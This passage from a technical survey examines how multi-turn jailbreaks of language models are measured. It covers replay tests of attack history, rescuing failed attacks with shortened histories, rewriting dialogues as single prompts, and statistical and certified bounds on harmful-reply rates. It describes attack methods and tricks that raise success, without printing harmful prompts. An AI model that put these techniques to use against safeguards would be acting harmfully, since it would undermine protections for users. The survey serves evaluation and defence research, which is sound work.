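Most studies that report a gain from conversation do not meet these conditions. *MultiBreak* compared multi-turn scripts already selected because they worked with newly generated single prompts. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a review with its own experiments, comes closer by adding a group of persistent attackers who rephrase the request after each refusal. Against GPT-4o, one direct request succeeded 12% of the time, persistent rephrasing 18%, and Foot-In-The-Door 71%. The pattern was similar on three other models. However,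 the persistent attackers seem to have continued in the same conversation, where earlier refusals can encourage further ones, so their approach was probably weaker than a series of fresh attempts.

Another of their experiments avoids that problem by keeping the number of turns fixed and changing only the lead-up to the final request. With Llama 3 as the target, the success rate was 82% when the preparatory questions became steadily more harmful, 46% when they stayed mild and 48% when their order was random. The way the conversation developed therefore made a large difference for Llama 3, which the number of messages cannot explain. The differences were small or absent on some of the other six models.

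He and colleagues made the most direct comparison, testing single-prompt and multi-turn attacks with roughly equal numbers of calls and the same judge. Which type of attack did better depended on the target model. Against Qwen2.5-7B, the best single-prompt method, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded on 71.1% of HarmBench goals and Crescendo on 64.2%. Against GPT-oss-20B, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on only 3.8%, while ActorAttack, an earlier version of ActorBreaker, reached 40.9%. Even five independent runs of AutoDAN-Turbo at that rate would succeed on at most about 17% of goals. Repetition may therefore explain much of the apparent multi-turn advantage on weakly defended models, but it cannot plausibly explain the gap on GPT-oss-20B.

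## Effective horizon: how much of the history an attack needs

Conversations succeed far more often than repeated single prompts on targets such as GPT-oss-20B, but the success rate doesn't show which parts of a conversation mattered. An attacker may use three messages to learn how the target reacts and then get the harmful reply with the last two. In October 2026, Wei and colleagues tried to measure how much of the history an attack needs by dropping the earliest messages of a finished attack and sending the rest to the target in a new conversation.

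### Replaying the end of an attack

Suppose an attacker has sent the messages u_1, …, u_T, and the judge gave the reply at turn j a score of v_j. The test has four steps:

1. Keep the last k messages up to turn j, word for word, and drop everything before them.
2. Send them in a new conversation, in which the target writes new replies.
3. Have the judge score the last reply. Call this score w_k.
4. Count the replay as a success if w_k ≥ v_j − ε, where ε is a small tolerance.

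The *effective horizon* is the shortest length that succeeds:

H = min { k : w_k ≥ v_j − ε }

Dividing H by j gives a ratio that can be compared across attacks of different lengths. A ratio of 1 means that only the full sequence worked. If no length worked, including the full one, the horizon is undefined.

One of the paper's examples is a five-turn attack that began with a neutral question about inequality and ended with demeaning remarks by a fictional character. The judge scored the turns 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5, the maximum. The last message scored 4 when replayed alone, and the last two together scored 5, so H = 2 and the ratio is 0.4.

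Wei and colleagues ran the test on successful attacks by X-Teaming and by TROJail, a trained attacker, using 200 harmful goals and at most five turns. The average ratio for two-turn attacks was 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail, and the averages for longer attacks were around 0.5 to 0.6. Few of X-Teaming's successes took all five turns, so the researchers repeated the X-Teaming test with 1,500 goals. The 111 successful five-turn attacks averaged 0.51, or about 2.6 messages out of five.

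The two-turn figure is easy to convert into a share of attacks, because the ratio for a two-turn attack can only be 0.5 or 1. If a share p needed only the last message, then

0.5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 0.73, so p = 0.54.

By this test, 54% of X-Teaming's two-turn successes needed only the last message. For TROJail the share was 64%.

### How much of this could be chance

The effective horizon is the length of the shortest successful replay among up to five. Because each replay can succeed or fail partly by luck, one lucky short replay gives a short horizon, even if replays of that length rarely succeed.

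Two invented cases show how much this could matter. In the first, the history makes no difference, and a replay of any length has a 20% chance of success. Among attacks for which at least one replay works, the average ratio is 0.72 for two turns and 0.51 for five, almost exactly the published figures for X-Teaming. In the second, the full five-message sequence always works, and each shorter replay has a 30% chance of success. The average ratio is then 0.55, although the attacker needs all five messages to succeed reliably. Attacks that need very little of their history and attacks that need all of it can therefore both produce an average near one half.

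More data would distinguish these cases. Wei and colleagues tried the full-length replay, but they don't report how often it succeeded or how many horizons were undefined. In the first invented case, 0.8^5, or about 33%, of five-turn attacks would have no defined horizon, so a much lower share would rule that case out. Wei and colleagues also suggest repeating replays as an improvement, but they don't report doing so.

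Evidence on how much replays vary is mixed. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, under different random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how random the replies are). For 18–28% of the prompts, the judge's label changed at least once between refusal, partial answer and compliance. Labels were least stable for prompts that the model answered more often, which suggests that replays of successful jailbreaks could vary more. But in the *MultiBreak* replays of human attacks, extra tries helped only a little, so most conversations either worked repeatedly or kept failing. If X-Teaming's attacks are similar, chance explains only part of the result.

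The deletion test by He and colleagues gives some independent support. They set the target's temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness, and the final reply was still harmful after just over half of the deletions from successful attacks. But each deletion replaced only one exchange with a note and left the target's other replies unchanged. The test suggests that successful attacks often contain unnecessary exchanges, but it doesn't confirm that the first half is usually dispensable.

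A better estimate would replay every length several times and compare success rates:

H = min { k : p_k ≥ p_j − δ },

where p_k is the success rate for the last k messages, p_j the rate for the full sequence and δ the loss the tester will accept. Replaying a five-turn attack once at every length takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 calls to the target. Twenty rounds take 300 calls per attack, or 33,300 for all 111. That is affordable, although 20 replays still leave a standard error of about 11 percentage points on a rate near 50%.

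### Finding an attack and repeating it

Even a perfect measurement would only show what an attacker needs to repeat a known attack. Wei and colleagues note that the early turns may have shown the attacker how the target responds, or supplied the framing that the later messages use. Someone who doesn't already know the attack may need all five turns to find the two that work.

With the first section's list of 100 messages, a tester running one conversation per second could try all 10,000 two-message sequences in under three hours, while trying all the five-message sequences would take centuries. But the two-message search only works if the right two messages are already on the list. X-Teaming wrote its messages during the conversation, after reading the target's replies, and a short horizon doesn't show that it could have written them without those replies.

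SEMA succeeds despite writing its whole script in advance, which is evidence that an attacker doesn't always need live replies. Feng and colleagues argue that reading replies can even hurt the attack, because a mild deflection early on may draw the attacker towards a harmless subject. However, their attacker learned from a target's replies during training.

Shortening a conversation is therefore useful to testers once a search has found a failure. If repeated replays confirm that a two-message version still produces the failure, it takes less compute to rerun on each new model than a five-message one. A search limited to two messages from the start could miss the failure altogether.

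### Continuing a failed attack from a shorter history

Wei and colleagues also used the horizon to rescue failed attacks. X-Teaming and ActorBreaker each made a five-turn attempt at 159 HarmBench goals on six targets. Every failed attempt then got up to five more turns, which the researchers started from three different points: the end of the failed conversation, its highest-scoring turn with the full history before it, and the same turn with only the shortest ending of that history that had recovered its score. When no shorter ending recovered the score, they kept the full history up to that turn.

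| Starting point for the extra turns | X-Teaming on GPT-5.6 Luna, final success | X-Teaming, average gain | ActorBreaker, average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the failed conversation | 22.0% | 8.8 points | 14.2 points |
| Best turn, full history | 25.1% | 10.5 points | 14.2 points |
| Best turn, shortened history | 33.9% | 17.4 points | 19.2 points |

Before the extra turns, X-Teaming had succeeded on 13.8% of goals against GPT-5.6 Luna. The extra turns raised this to 33.9% with a shortened history and to 22.0% when the attack simply carried on. Part of that gap comes from going back to a better turn, so the fairer comparison is with the 25.1% reached by an attacker that restarts from the same turn. The remaining gap of 8.8 points is 14 goals out of 159. The shortened history also did best in all 12 combinations of attack and target, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

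Finding the short ending takes extra calls. For X-Teaming, the attacks made up for these by finishing sooner, averaging 16.3 calls per goal in total, compared with 16.6 for the best turn with its full history. For ActorBreaker, the average total rose from 6.1 to 8.6, so part of its gain may come from using about 40% more calls.

The extra calls could also help by giving the method several chances at a favourable starting point. Each replay produces new replies, and the method keeps a replay that scores at least as high as the old best. The attacker with the full history gets only one chance. A stricter control would replay the full history equally often and keep a run that reached the same score.

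A shorter history might still help, because the history of a failed attack is likely to contain refusals and warnings, which can make further ones more likely. Work on ordinary conversations has found a related effect. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes "context pollution", in which a mistake or stylistic habit in one answer spreads to later ones, and reports that models can often answer as well with much less of the conversation. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), neutralising a model's earlier answers while keeping the history the same length changed its later behaviour, though the effect varied by model and task. Neither result shows that this happened in the failed jailbreaks.

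### Weaker credit for early turns

TROJail's training gives every message in a successful attack the same credit for the final result. Wei and colleagues multiplied this credit by a factor β for messages before the effective horizon and left the rest of the training unchanged. Setting β to 0 removes this credit from the early messages, while β = 1 is the same as TROJail's original training.

They trained attackers against three small open models and tested them on three sets of goals, with three attempts per goal. For each target they chose the best β out of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on HarmBench, then kept it for the other two sets. Average success rose by 6.9 points over all nine tests, and by 6.4 points over the six that weren't used to choose β.

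Averaging the published results for each fixed value of β shows how much the gain depends on that choice:

| Credit kept by early messages | Average success over nine tests |
|---|---|
| All of it (β = 1) | 86.8% |
| β = 0.3 | 85.3% |
| β = 0.2 | 86.3% |
| β = 0.1 | 90.0% |
| None (β = 0) | 86.8% |
| Best of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for each target | 93.6% |

Only a factor of 0.1 beat the original training on average when applied to every target. The results for individual targets are also erratic. Against Llama 3.1 8B, a factor of 0.1 raised success on HarmBench from 85.8% to 95.3%, while 0.3 lowered it to 77.5%. Against Qwen2.5-7B, 0.3 did better than 0.1.

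Reinforcement learning results often vary with the random seed, and the paper's error bars cover repeated evaluations of the trained attackers, not repeated training. Choosing a β on HarmBench also means choosing one trained attacker, and if that attacker came from a lucky run, it would do well on the other two sets too. The 6.9 points therefore show that some attackers trained this way were stronger, but they are weak evidence that the effective horizon correctly identifies the messages that deserve less credit.

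The paper also tests a defence called TurnGate, a model that decides at every turn whether to block a conversation. Its training normally scores each decision by the rewards from that turn and all later ones. Training with only the reward from the same turn worked almost as well. With a separate blocking threshold for each version, it scored 0.661 instead of 0.664 on a combined measure of catching attacks and letting harmless chats through. Both versions read the entire conversation, so the result does not mean that a defence can ignore early messages.

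### Rewriting a dialogue as one prompt

M2S ("multi-turn to single-turn") shortens attacks in a different way. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, took 537 successful attack conversations by Scale AI's human testers, removed the target's replies and put all the attacker's messages into one prompt for the target to answer at once. They used three fixed layouts: a bulleted list, a numbered list and program code.

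The abstract reports gains of up to 17.5 percentage points over the original conversations. That figure is for GPT-4o, and it compares the best of three layouts for each conversation with a single run of the original. The results for single layouts are less dramatic:

| Target | Original conversation | Range for single layouts | Best of three layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
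| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |

Of the 12 single-layout results, half are higher than those of the original conversations and half are lower, with an average gain of under two points. The share of replies with the highest possible harm score fell in ten of the 12. So one prompt can often replace a conversation, but the claim that it is usually stronger depends on giving it three tries. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) had already found that the same content could produce different outcomes when sent as one prompt or over several turns, and that neither form was consistently safer.

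An M2S prompt keeps all of the attacker's messages but drops the target's replies and the breaks between turns, whereas a replay used to measure the effective horizon drops the early messages and runs the rest as separate turns, with new replies from the target. An attack could therefore work as a single prompt and still have a ratio of 1, if its last message depends on something in the opening one.

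The conversion cut the average input from 2,732 tokens to 1,096, partly by removing the target's answers. But some tactics stop working in a single prompt. Ha and colleagues found that telling the model to continue from its own refusal seemed to depend on having several turns, which makes sense because a single prompt contains no refusal to continue from.

### The shortest description of the user's side

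Counting messages treats a one-line question and a page of elaborate fiction as equal. Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, propose counting how much information the user has to supply. Their starting point is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given text. For a conversation, they add up the complexity of each user message given everything before it:

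CC = K(u_1) + K(u_2 | h_1) + … + K(u_n | h_(n−1))

The *minimum conversational complexity* of a harmful output is the lowest CC of any conversation that leads to it. No algorithm can compute K in general, so they estimate it with a language model as a stand-in for a typical user:

K(u_i | h_(i−1)) ≈ −log₂ p(u_i | h_(i−1)),

where p is the probability that the stand-in model gives to the message. A message with a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs 10 bits. In one of their illustrations, a garbled string has a raw length of 128 bits and a plain two-step conversation has 504, but their estimated complexities are 134 and 115. The conversation is longer, yet an ordinary user is more likely to come up with it.

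Burden and colleagues applied the estimate to about 40,000 conversations in which people had tried to get harmful replies from older Anthropic models. The simplest clearly harmful conversation was estimated at 43.7 bits for a model without safety training, 56.8 for one trained on human feedback and 73.5 for one that filtered several candidate replies. This is the order one would hope for, but these are only the lowest values in the conversations collected, and the true minimum for each model may be lower. The samples contained 1,401, 158 and 22 clearly harmful conversations respectively, and a smaller sample is less likely to include a very simple one.

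Harmful conversations in that collection tended to be more complex than harmless ones, though the two groups overlapped heavily. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) compared a sample from more than two million real conversations on a dozen measures and found negligible differences on most of them. The results may conflict less than they seem to, because the 2024 measure adds up bits over a whole conversation and had a correlation of 0.95 with length, while Creo and colleagues measured individual turns. They also counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak whenever a classifier rated both the user's and the model's messages as toxic, which would include an exchange of insults that nobody meant as an attack.

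Complexity comes closer than the effective horizon to measuring how hard an attack is to find. If a tester drew user messages at random from the stand-in model, a particular 20-bit conversation would turn up about once in 2^20 (roughly a million) tries. Finding some harmful conversation could be much easier, because other wordings may also work and a deliberate attacker doesn't draw at random.

The shortest replay can also be harder to come up with than the full conversation. Suppose three messages take 15, 10 and 8 bits in context, 33 in total. The last one might work alone but take 40 bits as an opening message, because it mentions something that only makes sense after the other two. The effective horizon would then be one message, but a user would be more likely to send all three in order than to open with the last.

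## C3LLM: statistical bounds over a distribution of conversations

To estimate how often conversations turn harmful, rather than how hard a harmful one is to find, we need a rule for drawing whole conversations at random. C3LLM, which Wang and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, provides several such rules. It puts a confidence interval around the share of conversations that turn harmful, p_D in the notation of the first section.

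### From a list of questions to an interval

C3LLM works on one scenario at a time, and each scenario has one harmful goal from HarmBench. The procedure has five steps:

1. Three language models write questions that relate to the goal but are less harmful than it. The researchers keep 100 of them.
2. A program links the questions in a graph. An edge joins two questions if their similarity in meaning, computed by a small language model, lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The upper limit keeps near-duplicates apart.
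3. A random process picks five questions, never using the same one twice.
4. The target answers them in order within one conversation, and GPT-4o judges the replies. A single harmful reply makes the whole conversation count as harmful.
5. After 50 conversations, the program computes a 95% confidence interval for the share that are harmful.

The interval is a *Clopper–Pearson interval*, an exact confidence interval for a proportion that dates from 1934. If x of n conversations were harmful, its two ends solve

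Pr[ Bin(n, p_low) ≥ x ] = α/2 and Pr[ Bin(n, p_high) ≤ x ] = α/2,

where Bin(n, p) is the number of failures in n independent trials that each fail with probability p, and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. At the lower end, a result as high as x would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end a result as low as x would. "Exact" means that the method uses the binomial distribution itself instead of an approximation that breaks down for small samples or rare events.

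If x is 0, the lower end is 0 and the upper end is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n). Fifty conversations without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 7.1%.

### Three ways to choose the questions

- *Random node* picks each question at random from those not yet used, ignoring the edges. In the main experiments, each question also had a one-in-five chance of getting a jailbreak instruction in front of it, so about two-thirds of these conversations contained at least one.
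- *Graph path* follows the edges, so each question relates to the one before. The program picks the last question first and works backwards. In one version the last question can be any of the 100, and in the other it has to be close in meaning to the harmful goal.
- *Adaptive with rejection* also follows the edges, but reacts to the target. After an answer, it favours neighbouring questions at least as close to the goal as the current one. After a refusal, it favours neighbours further away.

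The adaptive process is a simple policy that reacts only to whether the target refused. Since models refuse different questions, the same policy produces a different mix of conversations for each model. The samples are still independent, because no information carries over from one conversation to the next.

### Bounds for six models

Wang and colleagues used 28 scenarios about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each scenario, they sampled 50 five-turn conversations from each of four distributions (counting both versions of the graph path), which comes to 68,000 calls to each target model. The six target models date from July 2024 to August 2025, so all are now more than a year old. The table shows the median interval over the 40 cybercrime scenarios.

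| Model | Random node with jailbreaks | Graph path, any ending | Graph path, ending near the goal | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Mistral Large (July 2024) | 65.2–89.2% | 40.3–69.1% | 53.3–80.5% | 56.5–83.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 37.4–66.3% | 26.4–54.8% | 43.2–71.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
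| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| Nova Premier (April 2025) | 0.0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.0–7.1% |

The abstract's "certified lower bounds as high as 70%" refers to DeepSeek-R1's 72.1%, which corresponds to 42 or 43 harmful conversations out of 50 in the median scenario. Nova Premier did best, largely because its built-in guardrails often block requests outright. Three of the paper's six authors work at Amazon, which makes Nova.

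Most models had lower figures on the chemical and biological scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4's median interval was 0.1–10.6% under all four distributions, and DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large shared the highest lower bound, 55.4%. On scenarios about other illegal acts, Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b had median lower bounds below 2%, while Mistral Large's reached 58.6%.

The 95% confidence applies to each scenario separately, so about two of the 40 intervals could fail to contain the true rate. The median interval only summarizes the others.

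The result also depends heavily on the choice of distribution. A tester could report that Claude Sonnet 4 turns harmful in at most about 20% of cybercrime conversations drawn from the random-node distribution, or in at least about 20% of those drawn from the adaptive one, and both reports would be correct. The inserted jailbreaks seem to have helped against the weaker models but done little against the stronger ones, for which related questions worked better.

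The intervals allow for luck in the sampling but not for mistakes by the judge. Suppose GPT-4o wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 250. It would then flag

1 − 0.996^5 ≈ 2%

of harmless five-turn conversations, or one in 50. That is exactly the count behind Claude Sonnet 4's 0.1–10.6%, so the low results could consist largely of judging errors. Errors could explain a result as high as DeepSeek-R1's only if the judge wrongly flagged about three harmless replies in ten.

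Wang and colleagues also argue that tests with fixed questions underestimate the risk. For DeepSeek-R1, the certified lower bound exceeded the harm rate for single questions by more than five points in 157 of the 160 combinations of cybercrime scenario and distribution. Much of that gap is expected, because a five-turn conversation has five chances to produce a harmful reply and a single question has one. The lower bound exceeded the harm rate for fixed five-turn attacks built from the same questions by that margin in only 22 combinations, and in only two for gpt-oss-120b. This comparison is demanding, since a lower bound from 50 samples usually lies well below the observed rate, but the results still give much weaker support to the claim about fixed conversations than to the one about single questions.

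### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 conversations and none is harmful. The two-sided 95% upper bound is

1 − 0.025^(1/1000) ≈ 0.37%.

The earlier calculation for Petri gave 0.3% because it was one-sided. If the distribution is uniform over the first section's 10^10 sequences, and the target always answers the same sequence in the same way, the result still allows up to about 37 million harmful sequences. C3LLM doesn't allow repeated questions, which reduces the total to about 9 billion sequences and the number that could be harmful to 33 million.

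More testing lowers the bound slowly. An upper bound of one in a million takes about 3.7 million clean conversations. A tester would need about 37 billion random draws to rule out even one harmful sequence among 10^10, so trying every sequence once would take fewer tests.

The paper uses an example interval of 0.4 to 0.6 to conclude that at least 0.4 × n sequences can trigger a catastrophic reply, where n may be as large as 100^5. Converting a probability into a count this way requires a uniform distribution. If a distribution puts half its probability on a single harmful sequence and spreads the rest over harmless ones, p_D is 0.5 but the count is one. C3LLM's graph paths are not equally likely. Even if each neighbour is equally likely to be chosen, a step from a question with two neighbours has probability 1/2, while a step from a question with 50 has probability 1/50. Random replies also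 make it harder to convert upper bounds into counts, because a failure rate of 0.37% could mean that every sequence fails 0.37% of the time.

A deliberate attacker who knows one of these sequences can send it every time, so ρ can be 0 even when p_D is below 0.37%. Liu and colleagues' worst-case bounds address that risk because they hold against every attacker in a class.

C3LLM's high lower bounds are therefore more informative than its low upper bounds. Picking prepared questions at random, without using what had worked before, drew harmful replies from DeepSeek-R1 in most cybercrime conversations. A deliberate attacker with the same questions could do at least as well.

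### Why measure a probability at all

Wang and colleagues prefer probabilities because some harmful conversation can be found for any model, so finding one doesn't help rank models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this from single prompts in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 openly harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B's most predictable reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests had drawn at least one harmful reply. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

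The five models still differed when judged by whether a harmful reply existed, but their ranking depended on how many replies the testers sampled per request. Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B at first but less safe after 1,000 replies.

In the same study, Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request in 25 ways, without trying to make it more effective. In one case, rephrasing raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A bound for one set of wordings may therefore be far too low for another with the same meaning. C3LLM reduces this problem by spreading its samples over 100 questions per scenario, but only three language models wrote all of those questions.

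A developer can reduce this problem by drawing the conversations from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, keeps the opening and has the new model write the next reply. The researchers tested this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, and for GPT-5.4 they predicted the outcomes without seeing them. The resulting rate is closer than C3LLM's to what ordinary users will encounter. But the method regenerates only one reply, so it can't show how a user would have responded, and it needs records that outside testers don't have.

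### Estimating rarer failures

Direct sampling of any kind becomes expensive when failures are rare. Angell and colleagues get round this with *importance sampling*. They alter the target's internal activity to make an unsafe version, draw replies from that version, and correct for having done so:

estimated risk = average of [ h(x) × P_target(x) / P_unsafe(x) ],

where h(x) is 1 if the judge finds reply x harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the target to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts for a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method needs access to the weights, and the experiments covered single prompts only. For conversations, the researchers propose multiplying the ratios from all the turns and using a model to play the user, but they have not tested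 this.

With a risk estimate for each query, a developer can also forecast the worst case. If a share F of queries have a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F^n.

When one query in 1,000 is that risky, the chance of at least one such query is 63% over 1,000 queries and more than 99.9% over 10,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) had made similar forecasts earlier, using the probability of one fixed harmful text as a stand-in for the risk. Angell and colleagues' forecasts were accurate, but their "unseen" queries came from a random split of the same rephrased requests, so the results show that the arithmetic works when new queries resemble the old ones.

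Testers without access to the weights can split a rare event into several less rare ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They draw random prompts, keep those with the most severe replies, search near them for worse ones, and repeat. If each of four rounds keeps the worst tenth, the prompts that remain after all four have a probability of about 0.1^4, or one in 10,000. The method gave estimates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations. However, they measured runaway length and repetition, not harmful content, and built their prompts from random strings of tokens. They warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

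Applying this to conversations could also cause the problem with greedy search described in the first section. Each round keeps the conversations that already look bad, so one that starts mildly but ends in harm could be dropped early, making the estimate too low.

### Bounds that hold with certainty

All of these methods can be wrong if the sample is unlucky. Two other methods avoid that risk for a single prompt by adding up the probabilities of the target's possible replies, which anyone with the target's weights can compute.

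*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) treats the possible replies as a tree with one branch for every possible next token. A program explores the branches that seem most likely to lead to harm. Whenever it reaches a harmful text, it adds that text's probability to a running total. The total can never exceed the true risk, even if the program chooses branches poorly.

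In one test on Llama 3.2 3B, a reply counted as harmful only if it contained one of three listed terms. With about 1,000 generated tokens, the program found a lower bound of about 6 × 10^−7 on the rate of harmful replies. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful reply and gave an interval from 0 to 4.9%. The program's bound proves that the risk is not zero, which sampling could not do, but the true rate could still be anywhere from one in 1.7 million to one in 20.

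*BEAVER*, by Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), computes both a lower and an upper bound on the risk. It always extends the most probable unfinished reply and checks each reply once it is complete. Suppose the finished replies that pass the check account for 70% of the probability, those that fail for 5%, and unfinished ones for the other 25%. The chance of a failing reply must then be between 5% and 30%, and completing more replies narrows the range. With the same budget, Wadhwa and colleagues' own version of Nazeri and colleagues' method identified fewer risky prompts than BEAVER, and it could not certify any prompt as safe because it gives no upper bound.

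BEAVER tested five open models on leaking private email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. A prompt counted as risky if BEAVER proved that more than 10% of replies would fail. On toxicity, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method did. The sampling method also had to give certain bounds, so it could count only the probability of the exact replies it drew, which is tiny for most texts. A tester who accepts 95% confidence would need far less evidence. Seven toxic replies out of ten give a Clopper–Pearson lower bound of 35%, well above the 10% threshold.

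BEAVER's more distinctive contribution is to certify risk at two levels, the individual prompt and the distribution of prompts. The researchers drew 300 prompts per task from a distribution of requests combined with adversarial instructions, ran BEAVER on each, and computed a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share that were risky. For every model, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy distribution were risky, with 95% confidence. C3LLM cannot separate the two levels because it runs each sampled conversation only once. A rate of 20% could mean that a fifth of the conversations always fail or that all of them fail a fifth of the time.

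Extending BEAVER to conversations would be hard. It limited replies to 16 or 32 tokens because the number of branches grows rapidly with length. The human jailbreak conversations in the M2S study averaged 2,732 tokens. BEAVER also covers only the target's unmodified word probabilities, so other randomness settings would need a new analysis.

### Writing the distribution as a program

A certificate is clear only if the distribution it covers is clearly described. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with C3LLM, is a small programming language for writing these descriptions. A Lumos program defines a graph, draws random pieces of it, turns them into prompts and passes the judged replies to a statistical method such as Clopper–Pearson. C3LLM's graph-path test takes 12 lines for a three-turn conversation, and a few changes make it adaptive. Another tester can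 read the program to see exactly which conversations a bound covers, and can change one assumption without rewriting the rest.

The language also works outside chat. One program tested a vision-language model, Qwen-VL, on driving scenes, and the model gave incorrect or unsafe responses at least 90% of the time for right turns in the rain. Another used BEAVER to show that Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts.

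C3LLM's intervals require every run to start from the same state, a condition that Lumos makes explicit. Chaudhary and colleagues require external tools, including the judge, to carry nothing over between runs and never to change their behaviour. The same must be true of the target, so the interval loses its 95% guarantee if memory or weight changes carry over between the 50 conversations.

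## MTCR: worst-case bounds over successive turns

Random sampling cannot put a lower bound on ρ, the model's lowest probability of staying safe against any attacker in a given class. In MTCR (Multi-Turn Certified Robustness), published in August 2026, Liu and colleagues try to build that bound from a certificate for a single turn.

### From one turn to many

MTCR represents the history so far as a *state* s_t, a list of numbers that an embedding model computes from the conversation. Each state counts as either safe or unsafe. At each turn the attacker sees the current state and sends any message within ε character edits of a reference message, and the target's reply determines the next state. The *k-turn certified robustness*, ρ_k, is the value of ρ for these attackers over k turns.

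Now let p be the lowest probability that the next state is safe, taken over every safe state and every permitted message. A bound on ρ_k follows in three steps:

1. The conversation starts in a safe state, so s_1 is safe with probability at least p, whatever the attacker sends.
2. If s_1 is safe, the same is true of s_2, whatever the attacker has learned.
3. Multiplying these conditional probabilities over k turns gives ρ_k ≥ p^k.

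The turns don't have to be independent, because p already allows for the worst state and the worst message. But the bound shrinks quickly as turns are added. If p is 0.95, the bound falls to 0.60 after ten turns, 0.36 after twenty and 0.08 after fifty. To guarantee 90% over twenty turns, p must be at least 0.9^(1/20), or about 99.5%.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic. If the target has a 5% chance of failing in one unusual state, never fails elsewhere, and the attacker can reach that state only once, the true ρ_20 is 0.95, but the bound is still 0.36.

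Liu and colleagues show with a memoryless example that no better bound holds for every system. In each turn, the system draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the new state is safe if the number is at most p. Neither the history nor the attacker's message has any effect, so the probability of k safe turns is exactly p^k. This system is nothing like a chat model, but it proves that a better bound needs some assumption about how one turn affects the next, and the paper proposes two such assumptions.

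### Dividing conversations into modes

MTCR assumes that conversations fall into *modes*, regions of the state space where a conversation tends to stay for several turns. For each mode, MTCR uses the lowest probability that a conversation remains both safe and in that mode for another turn. For each possible change of mode, it uses the lowest probability that the turn ends safely. Multiplying these probabilities along a route through the modes gives a bound for that route, and the worst route gives the overall bound.

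The paper's example has 20 turns and three changes of mode. A turn within a mode is safe with probability 0.98, a change of mode with probability 0.7, and p is 0.9:

0.98^17 × 0.7^3 ≈ 0.24, compared with 0.9^20 ≈ 0.12.

These inputs are not quite consistent. Because p is a minimum over all turns, including those that change mode, it would be at most 0.7 if a change really were safe only 70% of the time. The simple bound would then be at most 0.0008, and modes would help much more than the example suggests.

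However, the gain depends on the mode changing only a few times. With six changes instead of three, the mode bound in the example drops to 0.09, below the paper's 0.12 for the simple bound. The definition of the attacker doesn't limit changes of mode. A limit on edits might make frequent changes impossible, but Liu and colleagues assume that changes are rare without deriving it.

Modes also don't help if the weakest turn, whose safety probability is p or close to it, keeps the conversation inside a mode the attacker can reach. In the worst case, the conversation then stays in that mode, and the bound falls back to about p^k or lower. Modes are useful when the weakest turn is a change of mode that the attacker cannot keep repeating.

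The proof has a gap when modes overlap. It allows an error of up to a factor of κ at each turn, where κ is the largest number of modes that share a state, but corrects for κ only once over the whole conversation. This doesn't affect the main experiments, which use four modes that don't overlap.

### Why safety persistence cannot improve the bound

The other assumption concerns the *safety margin*, the distance from the current state to the nearest unsafe one. A system has (α, β)-*safety persistence* if, from any safe state and against any permitted attacker, there is a probability of at least β that the next state

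- is safe, and
- keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of the previous margin.

The same multiplication as before then gives ρ_k ≥ β^k. Liu and colleagues present this bound as an improvement on p^k whenever β exceeds p.

By their own definitions, β can never be greater than p. Persistence requires the next state to be safe and also to keep enough margin, so for every state and every message

Pr[safe and enough margin] ≤ Pr[safe].

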